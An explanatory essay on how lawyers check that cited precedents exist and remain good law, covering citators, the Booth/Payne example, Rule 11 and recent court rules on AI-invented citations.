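# What legal citation checking teaches about AI research agents

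## What makes a precedent good law and how lawyers check it

In legal citation checking, lawyers confirm that the sources in a court filing support its claims and still count as law. These sources, called authorities, include statutes and regulations. In common-law countries such as the United States, they are very often precedents, earlier court decisions that judges treat as reasons to decide new cases the same way. A decision gives a judge no such reason if it never existed or if a higher court has since discarded it. American lawyers have compiled indexes of discarded decisions since the 1820s. Invented decisions began appearing in briefs in 2023, after lawyers started drafting with chatbots. AI research agents, which search for sources and write up conclusions over many steps with little human input, can cite invented or discarded sources in law or any other field.

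### Precedent, holding and dictum

*Stare decisis* is the policy of following earlier decisions. Chief Justice William Rehnquist gave a standard defence of it in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991), arguing that it makes the law even-handed and predictable and that people can rely on it. He quoted Justice Louis Brandeis, who thought it usually "more important that the applicable rule of law be settled" than that the courts settle it correctly. Rehnquist added that the policy was not "an inexorable command", and the Court overruled two precedents in that case.

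Whether a precedent binds a judge depends on which court issued it. *Yellow Flag Fever* (Kirschenfeld, 2016) describes how this works in the United States. A federal trial court must follow the Supreme Court and the court of appeals for its own region, or circuit. Decisions from other circuits are only persuasive, meaning that the judge may adopt their reasoning but doesn't have to. A ruling from the federal appeals court in Atlanta therefore binds a federal trial judge in Miami but not one in Boston. State courts follow their own higher courts and, on questions about the US Constitution, the Supreme Court.

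Even in a binding decision, only the holding is binding. The holding is the court's answer to the legal question it had to settle to decide the case. The court's other remarks are dicta (singular: dictum), which later courts may find persuasive but need not follow. A dissent, the opinion of a judge on the losing side of the vote, is not binding either.

### How a decision loses its force

A decision is good law as long as no later court or legislature has taken away its authority on the point for which someone cites it. The definition is limited to that point because one opinion often decides several points and can lose its authority on one while keeping it on the rest.

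The plainest way for a decision to lose its authority is reversal, in which the losing side appeals and a higher court undoes the judgment in the same lawsuit. A decision is overruled when a court with the power to do so declares in a different lawsuit, sometimes decades later, that courts should no longer follow it. The Supreme Court first overruled one of its own decisions in 1810, two years after making it, according to Ogden's history of legal citation indexes, *Mastering the Lawless Science of Our Law* (1993). England's House of Lords did not expressly claim the power to overrule its own decisions until 1966. In *Payne*, Rehnquist counted 33 constitutional decisions that the Court had overruled in 20 annual terms, including some overruled only in part, such as *Shapiro v. Thompson* (1969), and one, *Hoyt v. Florida* (1961), overruled "in effect".

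A court overrules a precedent "in effect", or by implication, when it adopts a rule incompatible with the old one without saying that the old one is overruled. People then argue about whether the precedent was overruled. Ogden found in 1993 that the leading index still did not mark *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the 1896 decision that upheld racial segregation, as overruled, because its editors used that word only where a court had used it.

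Legislatures can also take away a decision's force. If lawmakers dislike how a court reads a statute, they can rewrite the statute, and the old decision then interprets words that are no longer law. They can almost never undo a constitutional ruling this way, which is one reason Rehnquist gave for the Court's readiness to correct its own constitutional mistakes.

Later judges also have milder options. They may limit a decision to its facts, criticise it, decline to follow it, or distinguish it, which means finding that the new case differs in a way that matters. Joseph Story, a Supreme Court justice who kept his own list of damaged precedents, complained in 1819 that judges sometimes hinted at doubts about a case in remarks so mixed up that it was "difficult to detach them from the case".

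### Four checks and a worked example

A proper citation check has four parts. The existence check confirms that the authority is real and that the citation leads to it. The quotation check confirms that any quoted words appear there as quoted. The support check confirms that the authority supports the claim, and the validity check confirms that the authority is still good law on that point.

*Booth v. Maryland* (1987) shows how much the answers can differ. Booth had robbed and murdered an elderly couple. The jury that sentenced him to death had received a statement describing the victims' characters, the family's grief, and the relatives' opinions of the crime and of Booth. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the Eighth Amendment, which forbids cruel and unusual punishments, bars such material from the jury unless it relates directly to the circumstances of the crime. Four years later,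 the Court decided *Payne*, in which a grandmother had told a Tennessee jury how a three-year-old boy cried for his mother and sister after surviving the attack that killed them. The Court upheld the death sentence and overruled *Booth* "to the extent" that it had held to the contrary.

Suppose that a defence lawyer today appeals a death sentence because the jury heard about the victim's good character, and cites "Booth v. Maryland, 482 U.S. 496 (1987)". The case is where the citation puts it, in volume 482 of the *United States Reports* at page 496. The brief quotes the Court as holding that "the Eighth Amendment prohibits a capital sentencing jury from considering victim impact evidence". Those words are in the opinion and were the Court's holding, so the citation supports the claim. It passes these three checks but fails the fourth, whether the case is still good law on this point, because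 states have been free since 27 June 1991 to let juries hear about the victim's character.

Nothing in volume 482 changed on that day. A reader can run the first three checks by opening the cited source, but cannot find *Payne* by reading *Booth*, however carefully.

The checks also fail independently in other ways. Each row below shows a different misuse, or attempted use, of the same decision. A dash means there is nothing to check.

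| What the brief does | Existence | Quotation | Support | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a volume and page where a different case begins | Fails | – | – | – |
| Garbles the wording, but states correctly that *Booth* bars relatives' opinions about the sentence | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Quotes Justice Antonin Scalia's dissent word for word as the ruling of the Court | Passes | Passes | Fails | – |
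| Quotes correctly the ban on evidence about the victim's character | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The ban on relatives' opinions of the defendant and the sentence is still good law because *Payne* overruled only part of *Booth*. Oklahoma's highest criminal court wrongly decided in 1997 that *Payne* had implicitly overruled this ban too, and it was still applying that reading in 2015, when it decided Shaun Bosse's appeal. Three relatives of Bosse's victims had asked the jury to sentence him to death, and the jury had agreed. In *Bosse v. Oklahoma* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court vacated the state court's judgment. No relative had given such an opinion in *Payne*, so the Court had no reason to reconsider that part of *Booth* there, and "it is this Court's prerogative alone to overrule one of its precedents". Lower courts must keep applying a Supreme Court decision even when later cases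 have cast doubt on it.

*Bosse* is also easy to overread. Justice Clarence Thomas pointed out in a concurring opinion that the Court had not said whether it had decided *Booth* correctly. A brief that cited *Bosse* as proof that *Booth* was right would therefore fail the support check, even if *Bosse* had a clean later record.

### From tables of overruled cases to online citators

To check whether an old decision is still valid, a lawyer has to find the later decisions that cite it. The old decision can't list them because, as Samuel Linn, who indexed Pennsylvania's decisions in 1857, put it, "no case can refer to future cases which then have no existence". An index called a citator solves this by listing the later cases under the older case they cite. The Library of Congress (2022) describes a citator as a list showing whether later courts have overturned a case's holdings or otherwise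 treated them negatively, and names Simon Greenleaf as the first American author of one.

According to Ogden, Greenleaf was a young lawyer in Gray, Maine, when he built an argument on an English decision that seemed to settle the matter, and the court told him that the decision had been overruled and had no authority. He resolved to find out which other cases had lost their authority. His *Collection of Cases Overruled, Doubted, or Limited in Their Application* appeared in 1821 with about 600 entries and blank pages for the owner's additions. By 1840 it had grown to 3,000 entries, some of them from Story's list. Reviewers liked the book but found one serious fault, which was that Greenleaf did not consistently say which point of a case the later court had rejected.

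American case reports grew from 18 volumes in 1810 to more than 8,000 a century later, too many for any one compiler to keep up with. In 1873 Melville Bigelow published an index of 20,000 cases whose authority had been damaged, taken from over 4,000 American and English volumes. It began to go out of date as soon as the next volume of reports appeared.

Frank Shepard, who sold law books in Chicago, solved that problem. His company dates his first citator to 1873, but Ogden found evidence for 1875. Shepard printed columns of numbers on gummed paper, which an office boy would cut up and paste into the margins of the reports. It was a poor index, because the columns showed where later courts had cited a case but not how they had treated it, so the lawyer had to look up every citation. But Shepard supplied supplements year after year, while most of his rivals published a book and did not update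 it. Klemp-Skirvin, in *Shepardizing citation research*, also attributes his lead over competitors to selling updates by subscription. By 1903, three years after his death, the company had moved to bound volumes and added letters to show how a case had been treated (affirmed, criticised, distinguished, overruled and so on) and small figures to show which numbered point of the old decision the new one had cited.

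"To Shepardize" became the ordinary verb for checking a case. Jerry Giesler, later a famous Hollywood defence lawyer, lost an early case by relying on a decision that a higher court had reversed. The judge called him into chambers and told him always to Shepardize, and Giesler had to find out what the word meant. *Shepard's Citator 150th Anniversary* (Kostek, 2023), the notes for a law library's display, estimates that Shepardizing took up 80% of research time before computers, because a lawyer went through four steps in the printed volumes for every case in a brief. In *ByoPlanet International, LLC v. Johansson* (2025), an order about AI-invented citations, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida recalled those hours among the shelves.

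Online checking began in 1975, when the research service LEXIS offered Auto-Cite. It covered only a case's own history, such as appeals, and not how other courts had later treated the case. LEXIS's competitor Westlaw put Shepard's online in 1980. The present line-up dates from the late 1990s. *New Shepard's vs. KeyCite* (Liebert, 1999) records that Westlaw launched its own citator, KeyCite, in the fall of 1997, that an overhauled online Shepard's appeared in March 1999, and that Shepard's left Westlaw that July. Bloomberg Law sells a third citator, BCite. LawNext's *New Citators from vLex and Paxton* (2024) describes Shepard's and KeyCite as the long-dominant pair and reports on two newcomers, whose arrival raised the question of whether a citator needs human editors.

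Scientists borrowed the idea of a citation index from Shepard's. William Adair, a former vice-president of the company, read about a project on indexing medical literature and wrote in to suggest basing an index on citations. Eugene Garfield, who worked on the project, took up the suggestion and built the *Science Citation Index*, which his firm launched in 1963. Scientists did not adopt Shepard's labels, and Kirschenfeld noted in 2016 that medical citation indexes still did not record whether a later article had challenged or discredited an earlier one.

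### How a citator is made

When a court issues a decision, the publisher's staff or software extract every citation in it and list the new decision under each older one. An editor then reads the passage that discusses the older case and assigns a label for what the court did to it. Shepard's editors choose from a fixed list of labels with written definitions, while KeyCite takes its phrases from the language of the opinions. According to Hay (2024), in *Shepard's Outshines KeyCite as Reliable Citation Service for Legal Research*, a page from Shepard's publisher, Shepard's relies on lawyers for this work and has them follow a 29-step process. Bad Law Bot, a tool from the research company Fastcase, originally used a cheaper method with no editor, which just searched opinions for the stock phrases courts use to record that a case has been overruled or reversed.

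Labels then become coloured signals, and the worst label in the list decides which symbol appears beside the case. These are the main ones in Shepard's, as Kirschenfeld and Hay give them:

| Label | What the later court did | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed, overruled | Undid the judgment, or discarded the decision as precedent | Red stop sign |
| Overruled in part | Expressly nullified one or more parts | Red stop sign |
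| Questioned | Doubted that the case still holds, for instance because of a newer ruling or statute | Q in an orange square |
| Criticised | Disagreed with the reasoning or result, perhaps without any power to change its force | Yellow triangle |
| Distinguished | Found different facts, or a need to apply the law differently | Yellow triangle |
| Affirmed, followed | Upheld or accepted it | Plus sign in a green diamond |
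| Explained | Discussed it without taking a side | A in a blue circle |

When Kirschenfeld studied KeyCite, it had two warning symbols, a red flag and a yellow flag. In either service, the symbol omits much of the later opinion. The reader sees a colour attached to the whole case, but not which point the later court attacked, why, or whether that court had the power to bind anyone. Assigning the labels also takes judgment. Liebert thought it was not very difficult to tell whether a court had reversed or overruled a case, but much harder to assess subtler kinds of treatment.

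### What the lawyer does with the signal

Looking up a case takes seconds. *Federal Caselaw*, a guide from Jenkins Law Library in Philadelphia, tells users to type "KC:" before the citation in Westlaw or "shep:" in Lexis. If a warning comes up, assessing it takes longer. The lawyer has to read what the decision that triggered it says about the older case, then decide whether it undermines the point she relies on. That depends on which part of the case the later court rejected and whether that court's view counts where she is filing.

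Negative treatment of a case often leaves intact the point a lawyer wants to cite. A partial overruling is enough for a red stop sign, so *Booth* qualifies for one. But a lawyer who had dropped *Booth* on seeing the red sign would have discarded the authority on which the Supreme Court later ruled for Bosse.

Some warnings appear because a court with no authority over the earlier case disagreed with it. In 1998 a federal trial court in Massachusetts refused to apply a test for government affidavits that a federal trial court in Illinois had used in 1982. Kirschenfeld reports that Shepard's labelled the Illinois case "criticized" and KeyCite labelled it "rejected". Both labels are fair, but a judge in Illinois is free to ignore the disagreement because neither court can overrule the other.

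He also looked up a 1994 federal appeals decision, *Mulhall v. Advance Security*, in three services. KeyCite's most negative entry was a later case labeled "declined to follow". Shepard's labeled the same case "criticized". Bad Law Bot found a different case, which described *Mulhall* as "overruled on other grounds". Lawyers use that phrase when the overruling concerned a point other than the one under discussion, and a lawyer has to read the opinions to know whether the overruled point is the one in her brief.

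The absence of a flag is even weaker evidence, partly because its meaning varies by product. In a comparison of 1,000 cases by LexisNexis (2026), which publishes Shepard's, KeyCite left 77.3% without any flag, while Shepard's put some signal on 98.7%. A missing flag is therefore normal in KeyCite but unusual in Shepard's, which usually uses a green or blue symbol to show that nothing is wrong.

Audits of the citators have found that editors also miss things, but even perfect editors would leave gaps because a citator can only follow citations. Liebert noted that a citator will not find a helpful decision that never mentions your case. It misses hostile decisions in the same way. If two courts in one state adopt opposite rules without knowing of each other, neither decision will carry a warning. A precedent can also lose its legal basis without any later decision citing it. For example, a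 state court might have thrown out a death sentence in 1989 because *Booth* required it to. *Payne* removed the ground for that ruling, but the index will not connect the two cases unless *Payne* or a later opinion cites the state case. Statutes create a similar gap. Shepard's warns of "legislative overruling" when a later source mentions it, so a decision can go without a warning from the day the new statute takes effect until someone writes about the two together.

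To cover these gaps, lawyers also search by subject, traditionally in a digest, which indexes cases by legal topic whether or not they cite one another. They can also run the citator on the older cases their precedent depends on, and read the current text of any statute the precedent interprets.

Lawyers run the search again just before filing, because courts keep deciding cases while a brief is being drafted. A Shepard's executive told Ogden that in the early 1990s its editors had to wait about three months after a decision for the version with numbered summaries, which they needed for part of their work. Liebert separated two delays that anyone using a citator should ask about: how long a new decision takes to enter the database, and how long an editor then takes to analyse its effect on older decisions. Until the editor has done that analysis, a case overruled last week can have the overruling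 decision in its list of citations but no warning beside its name.

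## The legal duty to check cited authority

American lawyers owe these checks to the court and, separately, to the client. A judge can penalise a lawyer for misstating the law even if the client lost nothing, and a client can sue over careless research that no judge noticed. Most of the rules behind both duties predate generative AI and don't mention citators or quotations. They set a general standard of care, and judges have worked out case by case what that standard requires of a citation.

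### Reasonable inquiry under Rule 11

In federal trial courts the duty comes mainly from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A lawyer must sign every pleading, motion and similar paper, and people who represent themselves sign their own. Under Rule 11(b)(2), anyone who presents such a paper certifies that its legal contentions are "warranted by existing law or by a nonfrivolous argument" for changing that law. They certify this to the best of their knowledge and belief, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances".

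Honest belief is not enough to satisfy this test, though before 1983 it nearly was. The advisory committee that drafts the rules concluded that the good-faith test had not deterred abuse and replaced it with a stricter test of reasonableness. In 1993 the committee added the word "nonfrivolous" to rule out what it called an "empty-head pure-heart" justification for a plainly hopeless argument.

The U.S. Supreme Court applied the stricter test in *Business Guides v. Chromatic Communications Enterprises* (1991). Business Guides published trade directories and planted small errors in them to catch copiers. It accused Chromatic of copying ten of these entries, but a judge's law clerk spent an hour phoning the listed businesses and found nothing wrong with nine of the ten. The Court upheld a sanction against the company, holding that its inquiry had to be reasonable and that sincere belief was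 not enough.

What counts as reasonable depends on the circumstances. In its 1983 notes to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the committee told judges to consider how much time the signer had, whether the filing took a plausible view of the law, and whether the signer relied on another lawyer or on the client's account of the facts. It also warned them against hindsight. A lawyer with one day to answer an emergency motion may therefore reasonably do less research than one with a month, but a citator search is so quick that a tight deadline would rarely excuse skipping it.

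A lawyer may still challenge a precedent. She may, for example, ask the Supreme Court to restore *Booth v. Maryland* in full. She doesn't have to say that she is asking for a change in the law, though the committee advised judges to be more tolerant if she does. But she gets into trouble if she cites the overruled part of *Booth* as if it were still the law.

The duty also continues after filing, because the rule covers "later advocating" a paper as well as signing it. If a lawyer files a brief on Monday and learns on Friday that a court has overruled her main case, she may not keep arguing from that case as before. But the committee tied this later duty to what the lawyer has learned, so Rule 11 does not clearly require her to rerun the citator after filing.

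Rule 11(b)(2) requires a legal contention to be sound, but a lawyer can cite an invented case for a sound contention. Suppose a brief correctly states that juries may hear about a murder victim's character, but cites a decision that doesn't exist. *Payne v. Tennessee*, a real case, supports the contention, so on a literal reading the signer has not breached the rule. However, *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that numerous federal judges have found relying on fictitious authority to be a clear violation, even when the lawyer did so unintentionally.

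### A duty the signer cannot delegate

In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), a lawyer, Ray LeFlore, signed papers alleging that the defendants had forged his client's signature on documents giving them rights to a film script. The trial judge found that the allegation had no basis and that LeFlore had not investigated it properly. He imposed a $100,000 sanction on LeFlore's firm and later shifted half of it to LeFlore.

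In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the rule, as it then stood, did not allow sanctions against the firm. Justice Scalia wrote that a signing attorney "cannot leave it to some trusted subordinate", or to a partner, to make sure that a paper is sound. By signing, the lawyer represents that he has applied his own judgment. Scalia called this a "personal, nondelegable responsibility" and thought that lawyers would take more care if they knew the whole penalty would fall on them. Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented. He thought that the individual and the firm could both be held responsible, and that a firm at risk of a penalty would monitor its lawyers better.

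In 1993 the rule's drafters sided with Marshall on the firm's liability, amending the rule so that a law firm must share responsibility for a violation by a partner, associate or employee unless the circumstances are exceptional. But they also repeated Scalia's word "nondelegable" to describe the signer's duty to the court. *Pavelic* is therefore still valid authority for the signer's personal duty, but no longer for the proposition that firms are immune.

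A signer may still have associates or librarians do the research. The 1983 notes list reliance on another lawyer as one factor in judging whether an inquiry was reasonable. But the signer is responsible for the result and cannot defend a bad citation just by naming the person who found it.

### How courts enforce the duty

Either an opponent or the judge can start the process of enforcing Rule 11. An opponent who wants sanctions must serve the motion and then wait 21 days before filing it. If the signer withdraws or corrects the paper in that time, the opponent may not file the motion. The committee created this "safe harbor" in 1993 because lawyers had been reluctant to drop doubtful contentions, fearing that it would look like an admission. A judge who acts without a motion issues a show-cause order, which directs the signer to explain why particular conduct did not violate the rule. The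 safe harbor does not apply to that order, though the judge should give credit for a prompt correction.

The penalty must be limited to what is needed to deter similar violations by the same person or by others in a similar position. It can be a reprimand, required training, an order striking the filing, or a fine. On an opponent's motion, the judge can also order the violator to pay legal fees that the violation directly caused. If the judge acts without a motion, any fine goes to the court, so an opponent who spent a day searching for a nonexistent case is not compensated.

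The federal courts of appeals follow their own rules rather than Rule 11. Appellate Rule 28 requires lawyers to support their arguments with citations, and Rule 38 allows penalties for frivolous appeals. Rule 46(c) lets an appeals court discipline a lawyer for "conduct unbecoming a member of the bar". In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) read that phrase broadly, to cover misrepresentations of law that result from a failure to check one's own brief. She wrote for the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, which fined a lawyer over an AI-drafted brief.

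Federal courts also have an inherent power, independent of any written rule, to punish abuse of their process. In *Chambers v. NASCO* (1991), the Supreme Court advised that judges should ordinarily rely on the rules when they are adequate. A federal statute, 28 U.S.C. § 1927, adds a penalty for lawyers who needlessly multiply proceedings, but a single bad citation may not prolong a case enough to trigger it.

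### Competence, candour and supervision

State authorities license and discipline lawyers, and most states base their conduct rules on the American Bar Association's Model Rules. Rule 1.1 requires the "legal knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation reasonably necessary for the representation". *Ethical Obligations* (Bast and Harrell, 2004) treats using a citator as one of the fundamental tasks this involves. A lawyer can violate Rule 1.1 without misleading a judge. In *Baldayaque v. United States* (2003), a prisoner's wife hired a lawyer to file a petition challenging his sentence. Without doing any research, the lawyer told her that the deadline had passed, when nearly 14 months remained. The federal appeals court in New York found that he had violated the state's competence rule.

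Rule 3.3, on candour, forbids a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of law to a court or fail to correct one she made earlier. It also requires her to disclose a decision from the controlling jurisdiction if she knows that it directly contradicts her client's position and the other side has not mentioned it. A lawyer who knows about *Payne* but still cites *Booth* for its overruled part breaches this rule. If she never ran the citator and so did not know, she probably does not breach Rule 3.3, but she fails in her duties of competence under Rule 1.1 and reasonable inquiry under Rule 11.

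Rules 5.1 and 5.3 cover supervision. Partners and managers must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the firm has measures to keep its lawyers within the rules, and Rule 5.3 extends this duty to cover help from people who aren't lawyers. A supervisor is responsible for another person's breach if she ordered it, knowingly approved it, or learned of it in time to limit the damage and did nothing. A partner can therefore face discipline over a citation in a brief she never signed.

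### Malpractice and the problem of causation

A client who sues over bad research has to prove that the lawyer owed a duty of care, that the lawyer breached it, that the breach caused a loss, and how large the loss was. Causation is usually the hardest to prove. The client must show that the original matter would have gone better with competent work, which in effect means trying the original case again within the new one.

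A malpractice claim over a lawyer's use of overruled authority often fails because the client can't show that the mistake caused the loss. Suppose a lawyer rests a client's whole case on a decision that a higher court overruled last year, and the judge dismisses it. The lawyer was careless, but if no other authority supported the case, the client would have lost anyway and is out at most the fees he paid. The client's malpractice claim is much stronger if a sound argument existed and the lawyer missed it through poor research.

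That happened in *Smith v. Lewis* (1975). A wife's divorce lawyer had not claimed a share of her husband's retirement benefits. He believed they were not community property, which California spouses own jointly, and had not researched the question adequately. The California Supreme Court upheld a malpractice verdict against him. It expected lawyers to know elementary legal principles and to find other rules that "may readily be found by standard research techniques". Even where the law was unsettled, the client was entitled to a decision based on reasonable research. A year later, the same court overruled *Smith* on a separate point about pensions, so anyone who cites it for the research standard should add "overruled on other grounds".

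### Outdated law in court before AI

Lawyers were citing cases that were no longer good law long before they had chatbots. Bast and Harrell use *Fletcher v. State* (1994), which is unrelated to the Experian case, to show what happens to lawyers who skip the citator. In that case, a federal court in Florida noted that the plaintiffs had relied on one case that a later court had overruled and another that a higher court had reversed.

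Lawyers can make the same mistake with statutes. Margolis (2007), in *Surfin' Safari*, cites *Brown v. Lincoln Towing Service* (1988), in which a federal court in Illinois dismissed a complaint because it rested on an expired statute. She also lists *Schutts v. Bently Nevada* (1997), in which a federal court in Nevada imposed Rule 11 sanctions for failure to do "minimally reasonable legal research". Gunder (2024), in *Rule 11 Is No Match for Generative AI*, cites the *Black's Law Dictionary* entry for "headnote lawyer", someone who relies on the publisher's summaries at the top of an opinion instead of reading the opinion.

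Despite these cases, courts did not police research strictly. Margolis found that judges rarely sanctioned a lawyer for poor research unless something else had also gone wrong. More often the client lost the point, or an appeals court declined to consider an argument made without proper authority. In *Bergquist v. FyBX* (2004), the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a complaint but disagreed that sanctions were warranted. It attributed the complaint to "ineptitude and misguided legal research", and the lawyer had at least attempted an inquiry. Rule 11 penalises an unreasonable inquiry, and a lawyer can make a reasonable one and still be wrong.

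### How better tools raised the standard

A standard based on ordinary practice rises as practice improves. In 1975 the California court thought it fair to ask whether a lawyer had consulted the familiar legal encyclopedias. By 2007, Margolis wrote, Westlaw and Lexis had become so widespread that lawyers were expected to use them at least to update their authorities and find the newest ones. The official comments to Rule 1.1 similarly call for methods that meet "the standards of competent practitioners" and for lawyers to keep up with changes in the law and its practice. In 2012 the American Bar Association added that these changes include the benefits and risks of relevant technology.

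Margolis wanted to go further. She measured competence by whether the lawyer used the standard techniques in the field and whether the result gave the judge enough authority to decide. Because judges had begun citing material available only on the internet, she concluded that competent lawyers had to search the web as well as the paid databases. She was arguing for what the standard should be, and she conceded that no single source stated what it was.

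By her reasoning, if most competent lawyers come to use AI for research, not using it might one day look careless. But the same tools make checking easier, so a lawyer who files AI output without reading it becomes harder to excuse. The Tenth Circuit Bankruptcy Appellate Panel found in *In re: Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Submissions* (2025) that generative AI platforms did not offer the accuracy that legal writing requires, and contrasted them with traditional databases "curated by human beings".

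### Rules written for AI

In July 2024 the American Bar Association issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI, which is advisory and creates no new duty. *Rule 11 Is enough*, an opinion piece in Law Week Colorado, points out that the opinion is based on existing rules about competence, confidentiality, candour, supervision and meritorious claims. Under the opinion, the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task, but before filing, lawyers must review the output, including its citations, and correct misstatements of law and any omission of controlling authority. Looking for omitted controlling authority comes close to checking whether a cited case is still valid, because the decision that overruled a case is usually controlling authority.

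Many judges wanted more specific rules. After *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the first widely reported case of invented citations from a chatbot, some federal judges began issuing standing orders, which apply to everyone who files in their courtrooms. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* is a demanding example. Every filing must include a certificate, signed by everyone who helped draft the filing, stating whether anyone used generative AI. If anyone did, the signers must also certify that a human reviewed the AI-drafted language for accuracy and that all citations refer to "actual non-fictitious cases or cited authority". The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reported in April that a court had rejected objections to what appears to be this order, including a complaint that it amounted to legislating from the bench.

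The Fifth Circuit considered a similar certificate for its whole court and decided against it. According to Elrod, a three-judge subcommittee drafted the proposal after *Mata*. It would have required lawyers and self-represented litigants to certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a human had checked the AI-generated text for accuracy. The court received 13 comments from judges, professors and practitioners, many of whom argued that existing rules already required accurate filings. The subcommittee then recommended dropping the proposal. The court agreed and posted a reminder on its website that lawyers must review their filings.

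Florida's rule on citations applies whether or not anyone used AI. By early 2026 several local courts in the state had adopted their own disclosure orders, and the Supreme Court of Florida wanted one standard. In *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026), it amended the rule so that, since 15 June 2026, anyone who signs a court filing also represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Judges can respond to a violation with anything from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. The Supreme Court also barred local courts from imposing their own AI disclosure or certification requirements.

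The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, has since taken the opposite approach from the Fifth. Henderson (2026) reports in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* that the court posted a rule in November 2026 requiring lawyers and self-represented parties to certify that a human verified all cited authorities and quotations. From the start of 2027, the court can respond to violations by treating the affected issue as waived, striking the document, affirming or dismissing the appeal, imposing fines, or making the offender pay part of the opponent's legal fees. Losing an issue or an appeal hurts the client, who may have had no way of checking the brief.

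Connecticut's proposed rule would allow case-ending penalties for citation errors tied to AI (Sawicki, *Conn. Court Rule Would Make Lawyers Verify All AI Citations*, April 2026). In November a committee was weighing a verification rule for Pennsylvania (Altoona Mirror, *State may require court filers to verify AI citations*, 2026). The federal court in Alexandria, Virginia, plans no standing orders on AI, but the law firm Baker Botts advises lawyers there to verify their AI-assisted citations. In Australia, a Supreme Court of New South Wales practice note that took effect in February 2025 covers lawyers who use generative AI to prepare written submissions. They must verify that their citations exist, are accurate and are relevant to the proceedings, and may not rely on an AI tool alone to do so.

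### Which checks the rules cover

The table shows whether each of these texts covers the four checks. "Named" means the text mentions the check directly, and "unclear" means a general word such as "accurate" might include it. The row for *Amarsingh v. Frontier Airlines* (2026) gives the Tenth Circuit's statement of a lawyer's "fundamental duty to the court", as quoted in Colorado Politics (2026).

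| Text | Existence | Quotation | Support | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 11(b)(2) | Indirect | Not mentioned | Indirect | Covered by "existing law" |
| Fifth Circuit's rejected certificate | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Colorado standing order | Named | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| New South Wales practice note | Named | Unclear | Unclear | Not mentioned |
| *Amarsingh* | Named | Named | Named | Not mentioned |
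| Florida rule 2.515(d)(2) | Named | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Tenth Circuit rule for 2027, as reported | Named | Named | Unclear | Unclear |

Only the oldest text in the table clearly covers overruled cases. The others were written after courts had seen invented cases, and their drafters concentrated on that problem. Yet Rodriguez lists citations to overruled cases among the signs that judges have come to recognise as marks of unchecked AI output, along with invented cases, false quotations and real cases that don't support the point they are cited for.

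How much Florida's sentence covers depends on the words "accurately cited". The narrowest reading requires only that the name, volume, page and date be right. "Booth v. Maryland, 482 U.S. 496 (1987)" would then be accurate even in a brief that relies on the overruled part of the case. A broader reading would also cover quotations and support, because a lawyer who attributes to a case something it did not hold has hardly cited it accurately. The words could also cover whether the case is still valid. Under the *Bluebook*, the standard American citation manual, writers should note when a later court has overruled a case, so a bare citation to *Booth* is arguably incomplete. The Florida court did not say which reading it intended.

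A Florida lawyer would be unwise to rely on the narrow reading. The same rule already had signers represent that there are "good grounds to support the document", and a brief that depends on overruled law may well lack them. The Colorado order also states that all filings remain subject to Rule 11. Because the new texts add to the older duties, the missing word creates less of a legal loophole than a practical risk that a lawyer who uses the new certificate as a checklist could complete it without opening a citator.

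Florida's sentence is also strict because its representation about authorities is unqualified, whereas the one about good grounds applies only "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief". On a literal reading, a lawyer who checked carefully and was still deceived has made a false representation, although the judge may decide not to penalise her.

### Whether Rule 11 needs amending

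The Fifth Circuit considers the existing rules sufficient. Elrod wrote that generative AI may be new but "the same sanctions rules apply", and that those rules are well equipped for these cases. *Rule 11 Is enough* similarly argues that judges should enforce the rule against lawyers who file unread AI output, rather than make every lawyer label every filing. It gives the example of a Colorado lawyer who filed citations invented by ChatGPT. A disciplinary judge suspended the lawyer in 2023 without relying on a special AI rule.

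Gunder disagrees about Rule 11. In 2024 she predicted that courts would generally be unable to use it against lawyers who were merely negligent in relying on AI. An opponent who spots the invented case must offer the safe harbor, which lets the lawyer avoid sanctions by withdrawing the brief. A judge can act without a motion, but the advisory committee expected show-cause orders mainly in situations "akin to a contempt of court". Some courts have read that as requiring bad faith, and a careless lawyer may not have acted in bad faith. Gunder thought these weaknesses had probably led judges to write standing orders, though she found many of the orders badly worded and inconsistent with one another.

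Part of that prediction has not held up. Rodriguez tabulated the federal cases and found many in which judges sanctioned lawyers under Rule 11 for unintentionally relying on invented authority. He also found some in which judges declined to, so the outcome can depend on the judge. The Fifth Circuit's decision does not settle the matter, because the court fined the lawyer under Appellate Rule 46(c) and its inherent power, neither of which has a 21-day safe harbor. The decision showed that appeals judges have enough authority, but Gunder's complaint was about Rule 11, which binds trial judges.

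It is unclear whether the penalties deter anyone. When the Fifth Circuit rejected its certificate, it concluded that existing rules were enough to deter misconduct, but in the 2026 order Elrod described AI-invented citations as "a problem that is getting worse—not better". She did not conclude that the rules were failing to deter lawyers, but Rodriguez does. He found that individual fines had ranged from $250 to $7,500, which may be too little to outweigh the time and money lawyers save by skipping the checks. But a rising number of cases is weak evidence against the rules, since the number would also rise if more lawyers used AI, and Henderson reports that one researcher's worldwide count fell in 2026.

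Rodriguez proposes four amendments to Rule 11. He would spell out what a reasonable inquiry into AI output involves and make clear that a judge who considers sanctions without a motion need not find bad faith. He would also remove the safe harbor for invented authority and give judges more freedom to compensate the other side. The first two amendments would mostly settle points on which judges now differ. The other two would partly undo the 1993 changes, which the committee made to reduce the number of sanctions motions and encourage lawyers to withdraw bad contentions early. Without the safe harbor, a lawyer who discovers an invented case in her own brief has less reason to admit it before anyone else notices. But an invented case is much easier to identify than a frivolous argument, so an exception for invented cases need not bring back the old disputes over what counts as frivolous.

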